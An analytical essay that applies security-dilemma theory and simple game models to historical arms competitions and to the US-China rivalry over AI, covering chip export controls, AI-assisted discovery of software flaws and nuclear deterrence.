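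Arland and Bressia are in the same position if each likes mutual restraint best. The first number in each cell is Arland's payoff and the second is Bressia's.

| Stag hunt | Bressia shows restraint | Bressia arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Arland arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that Arland's ministers assign to Bressia showing restraint. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p* to Arland, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, or *p* > 2/3. Ministers who put the chance at 60 percent will therefore arm, even though they would prefer that neither side did.

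Now suppose that better fortifications make it less dangerous to show restraint alone, raising the value of that outcome from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*, which exceeds 2 + *p* when *p* is above 1/2. The same ministers, who still see a 60 percent chance that the other side will show restraint, will now hold back, even though neither government has become friendlier.

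For any stag hunt, restraint pays when

*p* > (*M* − *S*) / [(*R* − *A*) + (*M* − *S*)],

where *R* is the payoff for mutual restraint, *A* for arming alone, *M* for mutual arming and *S* for restraint alone. The threshold rises with *M* − *S*, the extra loss from being caught unprepared. If restraint alone were a catastrophe worth −4, Arland would need to be more than 6/7 sure of Bressia.

Real disputes are often about the size of *S*. When American officials argued over whether to rush to develop the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about what to do.

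If arming alone becomes more attractive than mutual restraint, as when its payoff rises from 3 to 5, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Bressia shows restraint | Bressia arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Arland shows restraint** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Arland arms** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Arland now gets 5 instead of 4 by arming if Bressia shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if Bressia arms. In a single round, arming is therefore better whatever the value of *p*, even if Arland trusts Bressia completely. Both sides arm and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by both showing restraint. Restraint can be the better choice if the two expect to keep playing.

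Jervis found a ranking of this kind in a 1903 British army memorandum about railroads near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and that if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both built, they would have wasted their money, but Britain would be no worse off, so he recommended building. He never considered that neither side might build, though which game the two empires were playing depends on the value of that outcome. If Britain preferred it to having the only railroad, this was a stag hunt, and talks with Russia might have saved both the expense.

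### Gestures that a greedy state would not imitate

Promises do little to raise a rival's estimate of *p*, because a greedy state would make them too. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied an alternative, costly signals, which are gestures that a greedy state would lose too much by faking.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of his model, in which each state knows its own motives but not its rival's. Any state gets 0 if both arm and −1 if it alone shows restraint. A security-seeking state gets 2 if both show restraint and 1 if it alone arms. For a greedy state, those last two payoffs are swapped. In the first round, all payoffs are multiplied by a number *s*, which represents how much is at stake in that round.

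Suppose each state thinks there is a 1/3 chance that the other is security-seeking, and expects only a security-seeking state to show restraint in the first round. A greedy state that arms at once gains (2/3)*s* on average, but its rival will be on guard in the second round. If it fakes restraint instead, it loses (1/3)*s* on average but can exploit a trusting rival later, for an average gain of 2/3. It prefers to arm at once if (2/3)*s* > 2/3 − (1/3)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > 2/3.

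A security-seeking state that shows restraint in the first round has an expected payoff of zero in that round and 2/3 from cooperation in the second. If it arms, it gets (1/3)*s* and loses the chance to cooperate later, so it shows restraint as long as *s* is below 2. Restraint therefore reveals a state's motives when the stakes are between 2/3 and 2. At lower stakes, a greedy state has so little to lose that it would show restraint too, and at higher stakes restraint is too risky even for a security-seeking state.

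This range exists because being exploited hurts both kinds of state equally, but only a greedy state gives up a gain when it declines to exploit others. With these payoffs, a suitable gesture exists at every level of trust, though deeply distrustful states have to start with a smaller one. In a 2005 book, Kydd concluded that security-seeking states can come to cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But if arming alone were worth 3 to a greedy state instead of 2, no opening gesture would separate the two kinds of state once trust fell below 1/8. In a 2000 article, Kydd stated the general condition that trustworthy states must be more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

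Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all students, who played the game for small sums. As predicted, pairs of security-seeking players cooperated most in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate. Security-seeking players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative gestures at the lowest stakes but nearly 85 percent at the highest. However, trust grew much less than the model predicted. When players started with a 1/3 chance of facing a security-seeking partner, 60 to 80 percent of the pairs who could have cooperated failed to do so, even at intermediate stakes. Students may not behave like heads of government, but the experimenters had chosen conditions that favored cooperation, so the shortfall suggests that the model is too optimistic.

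A real example comes from the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return (Gorbachev, 1988, *Address by Mikhail Gorbachev at the UN General Assembly Session (Excerpts)*). It would disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, withdraw 5,000 tanks and the units trained for assault river crossings, and make the remaining divisions "unambiguously defensive". A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks and river-crossing units, while one that wanted only to defend itself could spare many of them.

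Snyder (1988) had not been sure that Soviet civilian leaders cared as much about carrying out a defensive doctrine as about announcing one. A commentary in the Los Angeles Times, *Gorbachev Finally Serves Up the Beef in Perestroika*, treated Gorbachev's cuts as the evidence the West had asked for, provided he delivered them. The British minister William Waldegrave welcomed them in a written parliamentary answer (Hansard, 1988), but noted that the Soviet-led alliance would still have about 2.5 times as many tanks and artillery pieces as NATO, down from 3 times. As the model requires, the cuts were large enough to be hard to fake but still left the Soviet Union safe.

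Such gestures are not always available. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a rising state has reason to behave well until it is strong, so its restraint today is weak evidence of what it will do later. Many gestures also leave an honest state more exposed, so it may hold back and become harder to tell apart from a greedy one. A rival may also be unable to tell which issue a gesture concerns, or whether the sender would be as accommodating on the issues the rival cares about most.

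### The Anglo-German naval race

Jervis considered Britain and Germany natural allies in many respects, yet they spent the years before 1914 building battleships against each other. Germany began a large program in 1898. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. By 1912 Germany was giving priority to its army again, and Britain kept its naval lead.

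The theory explains much of this. Neither side could build a navy that was plainly defensive, and because Britain depended on imported food, it would have fared extremely badly if it alone had shown restraint. Winston Churchill, who ran the Royal Navy from 1911, worried that even the battleships of small states might end up on the enemy's side and threaten Britain's survival.

The Anglo-German naval race was partly a security dilemma and partly a conflict of aims. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who built the German fleet, wanted to use it to make Britain give way in disputes around the world. When the two governments discussed a slowdown in 1912, the Germans wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral in a war on the Continent. Britain could not give this without leaving France exposed.

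The Anglo-German naval race shows why arms races and crises need separate explanations. Mines, submarines and coastal guns made it nearly impossible to destroy a fleet in its harbor, so neither navy had much to gain by striking first. When war came, both prepared to defend themselves. The rush to attack in 1914 took place on land, and the most famous arms race of the period did not produce it.

### Beliefs about offense before 1914

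Bismarck's wars, which ended in 1871, had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most European leaders expected the next war to be too. Jervis traces several features of the period to this belief. Governments sought allies in advance because a short war would leave no time to find them. They reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. Once war seemed likely, each army wanted to move before the other could finish assembling its troops. Germany, which lay between France and Russia, planned to defeat one quickly and then turn on the other. Its leaders thought attacking was the best way both to gain power and to avoid losing it, so their war plan does not show which they wanted.

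The governments were wrong about which side the weapons favored. Machine guns and trenches gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and soon the armies could not advance. Jervis argues that if the governments had known this beforehand, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory, and diplomats would have had more time.

Jervis admits that his theory cannot easily explain why the same powers, holding the same beliefs, got through several earlier crises without war. Some leaders also did not share the illusion. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared what a war would bring. The political scientist Keir Lieber went further, arguing in "The New History of World War I" (2007) that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway to dominate Europe. If he is right, greed explains the war better than misjudged technology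 does.

After the First World War, most leaders believed that defense had the advantage. Britain and France expected it to dominate again, so they thought they could safely be relaxed about German rearmament. In September 1939 their armies stayed behind their lines while most of the German army was fighting in Poland. But German commanders had been looking for a way out of the stalemate, and in 1940 their tanks broke through in France. The belief in defense had made the security dilemma milder, as the theory predicts, but it left Britain and France badly prepared for a greedy state.

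### Objections to the theory

Many critics deny that anyone can sort weapons into offensive and defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who took part in the disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive. Hitler's forts helped him by making it harder for France to aid Central Europe.

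The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied to such arguments that some weapons were clearly offensive or clearly defensive, even if no sharp line separated the two. Jervis agrees and suggests comparing weapons instead of labeling them. France could have used tanks to stop the German breakthrough of 1940, but it would not have needed them if Germany had had none. Germany needed tanks whatever France had, because it could not get through the French lines without them. Most delegations at the disarmament talks agreed that heavy tanks and heavy mobile guns were especially useful to an attacker.

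This reply does not fully address the fact that security-seeking states often have good reasons to want offensive weapons. They may need them to retake lost territory or help an ally. After the First World War, France promised to protect several countries in Eastern Europe, a promise it could keep only if it could invade Germany. Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones reveals little about a state's motives when its commitments require it to attack.

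The balance is also hard to measure. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, analysts first concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of the defense. Closer study cast doubt on this, and five years later Jervis could not reach a firm judgment. In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a more exact measure, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the defender's forces. This makes the question clearer, but the answer still depends on geography, skill and numbers, and analysts have to estimate it before a war tests their estimates.

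The hardest objection is that leaders act on what they believe about the offense-defense balance, and they misjudged it before both world wars. Jervis accepts this, which is why prewar Europe appears in two of his four worlds. But a theory about beliefs needs evidence of what leaders thought, such as war plans and cabinet papers. Without that evidence, it is easy to argue in a circle by inferring from an attack that the attacker believed offense had the advantage, then using that belief to explain the attack. Rivals usually keep such papers secret, so the theory is easier to apply to past wars than to a build-up still under way.

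## Why does one state's AI build-up look threatening to another?

Governments can seldom tell whether a rival's AI is meant for attack or defense. It is less clear whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage, because its effect differs from one kind of attack to another and may reverse as the technology improves.

### The same chips, models and staff

Suppose Arland builds a huge data center. Bressia's analysts can photograph it and estimate its power supply, which gives them a rough idea of how much computing it can do. But the same chips can run a customer-service chatbot and search Bressia's power grid for software flaws, and the same engineers can maintain both systems.

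The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubts that outward signs alone could show whether a data center is doing civilian or military work. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, an American research organization. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

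Jervis asked whether others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, ask the prior question of whether others can tell that a technology is serving a military purpose at all. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones. Governments' choices also affect how easily others can tell. By the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union kept their nuclear missiles in underground silos and launched their space rockets from above ground, so observers could easily distinguish the two even though the technology was similar.

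Vaynman and Volpe also look at how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. They examined 24 weapon technologies and found that states had failed to agree on limits for almost all those that were widely used and whose military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. Their essay for the RAND collection places AI in this "dead zone", partly because inspectors would see too many unrelated secrets.

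Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognize. A warship needs quarters for its crew, but a cargo ship fitted with AI navigation and missile launchers could look like any other freighter. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercial drones into weapons. Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time for such conversions from months to hours.

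Even if Arland admitted that a system was military, Bressia would still face Jervis's question of whether defensive weapons can be distinguished from offensive ones. A program that looks for weaknesses in Arland's own networks can look for them in Bressia's too.

### A force that nobody can count

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI cannot be counted the way brigades can, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A trained model is a set of files that its owner can copy onto any suitable chips or retrain for a new task, and neither change would show up in satellite images.

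*Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* (Meserole, 2018) distinguishes a military planner's uncertainty about how a rival will use AI from uncertainty about how powerful the technology will become. In the 1930s the major powers knew roughly what aircraft and mechanized artillery could do, but they did not know how an army would combine them until Germany invaded Poland and France. A public display, such as the Chinese navy's test of more than 50 drones that Meserole cites, can reduce uncertainty about use. But a display reveals only what its organizers choose to show, and little about what the technology will do in five years.

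Fearon argues that private information can lead rational states to war. If two governments assess the same AI differently, both may think they would win. Rendall and colleagues note that a government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already broken into its systems. Fearon is more hopeful in his essay for the RAND collection. If each side suspects that its systems are compromised, neither can be confident that a complex attack will work, which might make both a little more cautious. He expects this only if their abilities are roughly equal.

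### Finding flaws and fixing them

Some mistakes in software let intruders in. A flaw that the software's makers do not know about is called a zero-day, because they have had no days to fix it. AI helps both attackers and defenders find such flaws.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides get better at this together. In their simplest model, a system has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The defender has missed a share 1 − *D*/*N* of all flaws, so on average the attacker holds *A*(1 − *D*/*N*) that the defender does not know about. Here are the results for 100 flaws when both sides are equally good:

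| Flaws each side finds | Flaws known only to the attacker, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

Better tools help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender, because few remain that the defender has missed. If both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better at every stage.

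In the model, programmers add no new flaws, and a flaw is harmless once the defender finds it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the second assumption is the weak one.

Defenders have become very good at finding flaws. Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic gave selected companies and researchers access to a specialized model, found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature*. There are also hints that separate teams using AI find the same flaws, an overlap that favors defenders. In August a security firm used an OpenAI model to find two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Days later another team independently found the same flaws with a Google model, according to the newsletter article *Examine Your Assumptions*. This is only one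 case, but the flaws had gone unfixed for more than a decade.

Some widely used software may be running short of flaws. When Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, a common tool for transferring data, it found one minor flaw in 178,000 lines of code. Earlier AI tools had found more, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. So few flaws would be expected in code that defenders have already searched thoroughly, but curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, took the result as a sign that Anthropic had oversold Mythos.

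Attackers have gained too. Google's security researchers counted 141 flaws that attackers exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rise of about two-thirds, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Zero-day attacks rose from 8 a month to 11, but the researchers think most of the overall growth came from flaws that software makers had already disclosed. After an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more within seven.

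Disclosure helps attackers because a published fix, or patch, shows where the flaw was. In November 2026 Google reported finding a system that compared old and new versions of website software, worked out what each patch had repaired, and attacked sites that had not installed it. The Hindustan Times article *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that this was the first time Google's researchers had seen attackers use AI to find flaws and break in with no human involved.

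Installing patches is still slow. Bloomberg Opinion cites a study in which companies had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Many organizations take 30 to 60 days to fix a critical flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula can be adjusted to account for incomplete repair. If both sides find *x* of *N* flaws, and defenders fix only a share *f* of those they find, the attacker can use *x*(1 − *fx*/*N*). When *f* is below one half, this number keeps growing until both sides have found every flaw. If there were 100 flaws and both sides had found them all, a 26 percent repair rate would leave the attacker 74 to use. A shift in the defender's favor therefore depends on repair as much as on discovery, and in 2026 AI had sped up discovery far more than repair.

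Bloomberg Opinion's editors still think defenders have at least a temporary advantage, because attackers have exploited only about 0.2 percent of newly disclosed flaws. That rate is less reassuring about war than about crime, because Google can count only the attacks that somebody notices, and its figures would miss a zero-day that a government was saving for a future conflict. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool against about 30 targets worldwide, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026).

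Defending against such attacks can also alarm a rival. If Arland searches widely used software for flaws to protect itself, it also learns how to get into every Bressian system that uses the same software. Bressia cannot see whether Arland reports every flaw or keeps a few secret.

### Missiles, drones and armies

Other uses of AI may follow a different pattern from cyberattack. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered missiles fired at a warship. If the attacker fires *A* missiles, the defender fires *D* interceptors, and each interceptor succeeds with probability *P*, then *A*(1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*) missiles get past on average. When *P* is 80 percent, 2 missiles out of 10 get past 10 interceptors, and 20 out of 100 get past 100, so the attacker keeps gaining as both arsenals grow. This would change only if the defender could fill the sky with interceptors that did not get in each other's way, which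 Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt.

Very large swarms of small drones might eventually favor the defender, because defending drones could hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this outcome plausible but far from certain.

Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders on land, because better surveillance and targeting make it more dangerous for attackers to advance. Other writers fear that AI will help attackers by making it easier to invent biological weapons. A government therefore has to judge the offense–defense balance separately for each use of AI, with little combat experience to guide it.

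### The fear of a sudden shift in power

AI can also speed up AI research, because better models help engineers build still better ones. Some researchers expect this to lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which progress becomes extremely fast. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already be visible in how much AI engineering now relies on AI coding agents.

A rival's small lead in AI is frightening because it could become a large one. Suppose Arland is six months ahead of Bressia. If each country's AI doubles in ability every year, Arland's is never more than twice as capable. But suppose the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three, and so on. After a year, Arland's AI is twice as capable as Bressia's. Less than eleven months later it is eight times as capable, although Arland is still six months ahead.

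This is an extreme form of the commitment problem that arises when power shifts. A government that feared being left behind might try to stop its rival with a cyberattack, sabotage of a data center or a missile strike.

There are good reasons to doubt that power would shift so abruptly. Fearon notes that an army cannot use a brilliant design until factories have built it and soldiers have learned to operate it. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. Others think spying would soon allow rivals to catch up with any leader.

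Rendall and colleagues accept that preventive war is not the obvious outcome. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They think the danger of war would rise sharply if one side could see that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly.

Leaders' beliefs about AI may therefore matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this argument in the same collection as Fearon and advises whichever country is ahead not to exaggerate the military power of AGI. He admits that governments have little control over such exaggeration, because AI companies attract investors by making large claims.

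### Could AI expose a nuclear deterrent?

Some analysts fear that AI could combine data from many sensors to track submarines and mobile missile launchers, making Jervis's hypothetical example of easily found submarines real. Others fear that AI could make missile defenses nearly perfect. Either development would threaten a country's second-strike capability.

Better submarine tracking is alarming because even a moderate improvement could turn a hopeless attack into a likely success. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one. If that chance is 50 percent, the attacker would destroy all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If it is 95 percent, the attacker would destroy all ten about 60 percent of the time, and if it is 99 percent, about 90 percent of the time.

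But even at 99 percent, there is a one in ten chance that a submarine survives to retaliate, and the attacker cannot check the figure beforehand. Much of Fearon's reply rests on this uncertainty. A disarming strike would need thousands of steps to go right on the same day, and nobody could rehearse it. He does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chances of success.

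He also argues that the threatened country would respond. It could put out decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, it could keep them in large inland lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If missile defenses became too good, it could deliver weapons another way, perhaps by smuggling them in beforehand. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defenses cannot stop, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defense.

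Fearon concludes that being first to AGI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. He points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States but is quite secure from invasion.

Rendall and colleagues answer that fear of a first strike, even if mistaken, could make states quick to act in a crisis. Fearon largely concedes this. He thinks a planned surprise attack is unlikely, but that mutual fear in an intense crisis is a more realistic danger. He proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy, but a government already in a crisis does not have time to do this.

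Some of the countermeasures would also create new risks. Missiles that need no further contact after launch are safe from hacking, but nobody can call them back. A rival that learned of nuclear weapons hidden near its ports would be unlikely to see them as defensive. Fearon's argument is a good reason not to panic about losing a deterrent, but the steps that preserve the deterrent could start a new arms spiral.

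### Decisions at machine speed

AI can also threaten a rival by leaving it less time to decide. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, asking how American forces that kept humans involved would respond if a competitor's machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad." Each side might prefer to keep people in charge but let machines decide to keep pace.

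Armed forces already let machines act alone in a few urgent cases, such as shooting down rockets aimed at a ship or base. Automation is now spreading to offensive weapons. Vaynman and Volpe report that some long-range missiles are starting to use AI that can choose targets, coordinate with other missiles and plan routes around defenses. They cite the LRASM, an American anti-ship missile whose AI features are public.

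Scharre compares the danger to stock market "flash crashes", sudden collapses in price that programs trading within milliseconds have contributed to. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. No regulator can halt a battle, so states would have to agree on pauses themselves. Some Chinese scholars have speculated about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to direct.

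The greatest fear is about nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised that humans will decide whether to use them, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. A weaker state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might be tempted to automate its response, following the precedent of the Soviet "dead hand" system.

### Is it an arms race?

Politicians and journalists often call these build-ups an "AI arms race". Scharre, an American defense analyst, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that most of its uses have nothing to do with war. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which reserves the term for rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their competition. Normal growth is about 4 or 5 percent a year, while in an arms race it exceeds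 10 percent and may reach 25. Scharre cites an estimate that the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its defense budget.

That figure is too old to describe military spending in 2026, but the point about general-purpose technology does not depend on it. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that scholars tend to agree AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications.

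Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the better name for the competition, because one state's faster and more automated forces make others less safe whether or not anyone's military spending has risen sharply. States can also end up worse off without spending much. Germany's interest in chemical weapons during the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Both sides then suffered from gas, and neither gained a significant advantage.

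AI, like electricity, has many ordinary uses, which makes part of the dilemma worse. A government that feared German battleships could watch the shipyards, but one that fears a rival's AI has reason to worry about that rival's chip factories, universities and software companies, most of which are doing ordinary business.

Rushing is also dangerous. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. In April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. A military that believes it is in a race may field AI with the same haste, and if a system fails during a crisis, the other side may not believe the failure was an accident.

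## Are the United States and China in a security dilemma over AI or in a conflict of aims?

The American and Chinese governments each describe their own AI measures as protection and the other's as a bid for power. They would do this in a security dilemma, but also if one of them were greedy or if both wanted something that only one could have.

Jervis judged the Cold War by what each side wanted and whether it welcomed ways to reduce the hostility. Similar evidence exists for AI. If the two governments are frightening each other, one side's measures should follow the other's and ease when the other's do. But the order of events can't show whether this is a security dilemma, because a government trying to stop an aggressor also reacts to what the aggressor does. It matters more whether either government would relax if it had good reason to feel safe, and whether their goals are compatible,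 as they would be if both wanted to be safe from attack but not if both wanted to be ahead in AI.

### Chip controls and the ways around them

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of certain chips and supercomputer equipment that could help modernize the Chinese armed forces. A year later it added less powerful chips and more chipmaking equipment to the restrictions. It also extended its licensing requirements to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023).

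Chinese companies then rented access to the AI chips they could not buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips as data centers there sold computing time to customers in China.

In September 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close another gap by placing any company at least half owned by a firm on its restricted list under the same restrictions as the parent. Liu (2025), in *Beijing's anger at 'extremely malicious' US move*, reports that the change could affect tens of thousands of companies and that China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" in return. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After President Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the end of that month, each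 government suspended its new measure for a year. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, links the American suspension to trade negotiations with China.

The United States usually issued a new chip rule because Chinese companies had found a way around the last one, not because China had a new weapon. Each move led to another, as in the spiral between Arland and Bressia, but the United States was trying to keep an advantage and China was trying to escape the effects of the rules.

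China's effort to make its own chips also began before the American controls. Its government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and a second in 2019. It added a third in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two together. The controls probably gave Chinese leaders a stronger reason to spend on a goal they already had.

### Plans to lead

In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bomb. The commission could not bind the government, but a Chinese official who read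 its report would have had some reason to worry.

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", made an American lead the aim of national policy. It called for less regulation, faster construction of data centers and stricter enforcement of chip export controls. A month later the Chinese government issued its "AI Plus" plan, which focused mainly on spreading AI through factories, science and public services.

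Chinese companies have larger ambitions for the models themselves. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), Alibaba announced plans in September 2026 for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. These would be several times the size of China's largest published models.

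### The export rules of autumn 2026

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a license to export the core technology of a large model that met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
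- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety.

The draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. But it exempts technology that is already public, and the government promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the draft is mainly meant to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property and the state. The draft would also make it easier to block deals such as Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI startup that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators had reversed that purchase. The draft's threshold of 10²⁶ operations matches the one in a 2023 American executive order.

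Some outside analysts saw the draft as part of a cycle of retaliation. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia considered it a response to Western restrictions, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The trade expert Wendy Cutler told The National that she expected American countermeasures eventually (*China targets AI technology exports with new controls*, 2026).

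A month later, on November 16, the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts that limit at roughly the computing power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licenses for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

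The rule had origins other than retaliation, although its timing suggests that motive. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, nine months before the Chinese draft. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as head of Nvidia the week before in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. China rejects the allegation. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to signs of a split within the American government over whether to issue the rule at all. The Commerce Department's own announcement described the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

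Foreign officials cannot easily see such quarrels. Jervis observed in 1976 that leaders tend to think other governments are more unified and deliberate than they really are. A Chinese official who made this mistake could see a rule with a messy domestic history as one more step in a plan.

### What each side says about the other

Public statements from the two countries follow a regular pattern. The table compares four exchanges. The first comes from PTI's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*, the second from Liu, the September 2026 exchange from The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), and the last from VOA.

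| Occasion | American statement | Chinese statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI summit in Paris, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance warned that AI deals with authoritarian regimes mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" | Foreign ministry: China is against "drawing lines along ideological differences" |
| Rule on subsidiaries, September 2025 | Commerce Department: loopholes had helped exports that "undermine American national security" | Commerce ministry: "unreasonable suppression of Chinese companies" |
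| Dario Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Trump, on AI in general: "whoever wins AI, wins" | Foreign ministry: "Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" will only disrupt global AI governance |
| Rule on remote access, November 2026 | Commerce Department: remote access needs safeguards closer to those on shipping chips | Foreign ministry: the United States is "overstretching the concept of national security" |

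Like promises, these statements are easy to make and are weak evidence of intentions. The Chinese foreign ministry used the phrase about overstretching national security in both February 2025 and November 2026.

The September exchange is more informative because it began with a proposal for restraint. Amodei wanted AI companies around the world to slow down and thought this would require cooperation with China. But he also wanted "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" so that democracies would have time to slow down safely, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

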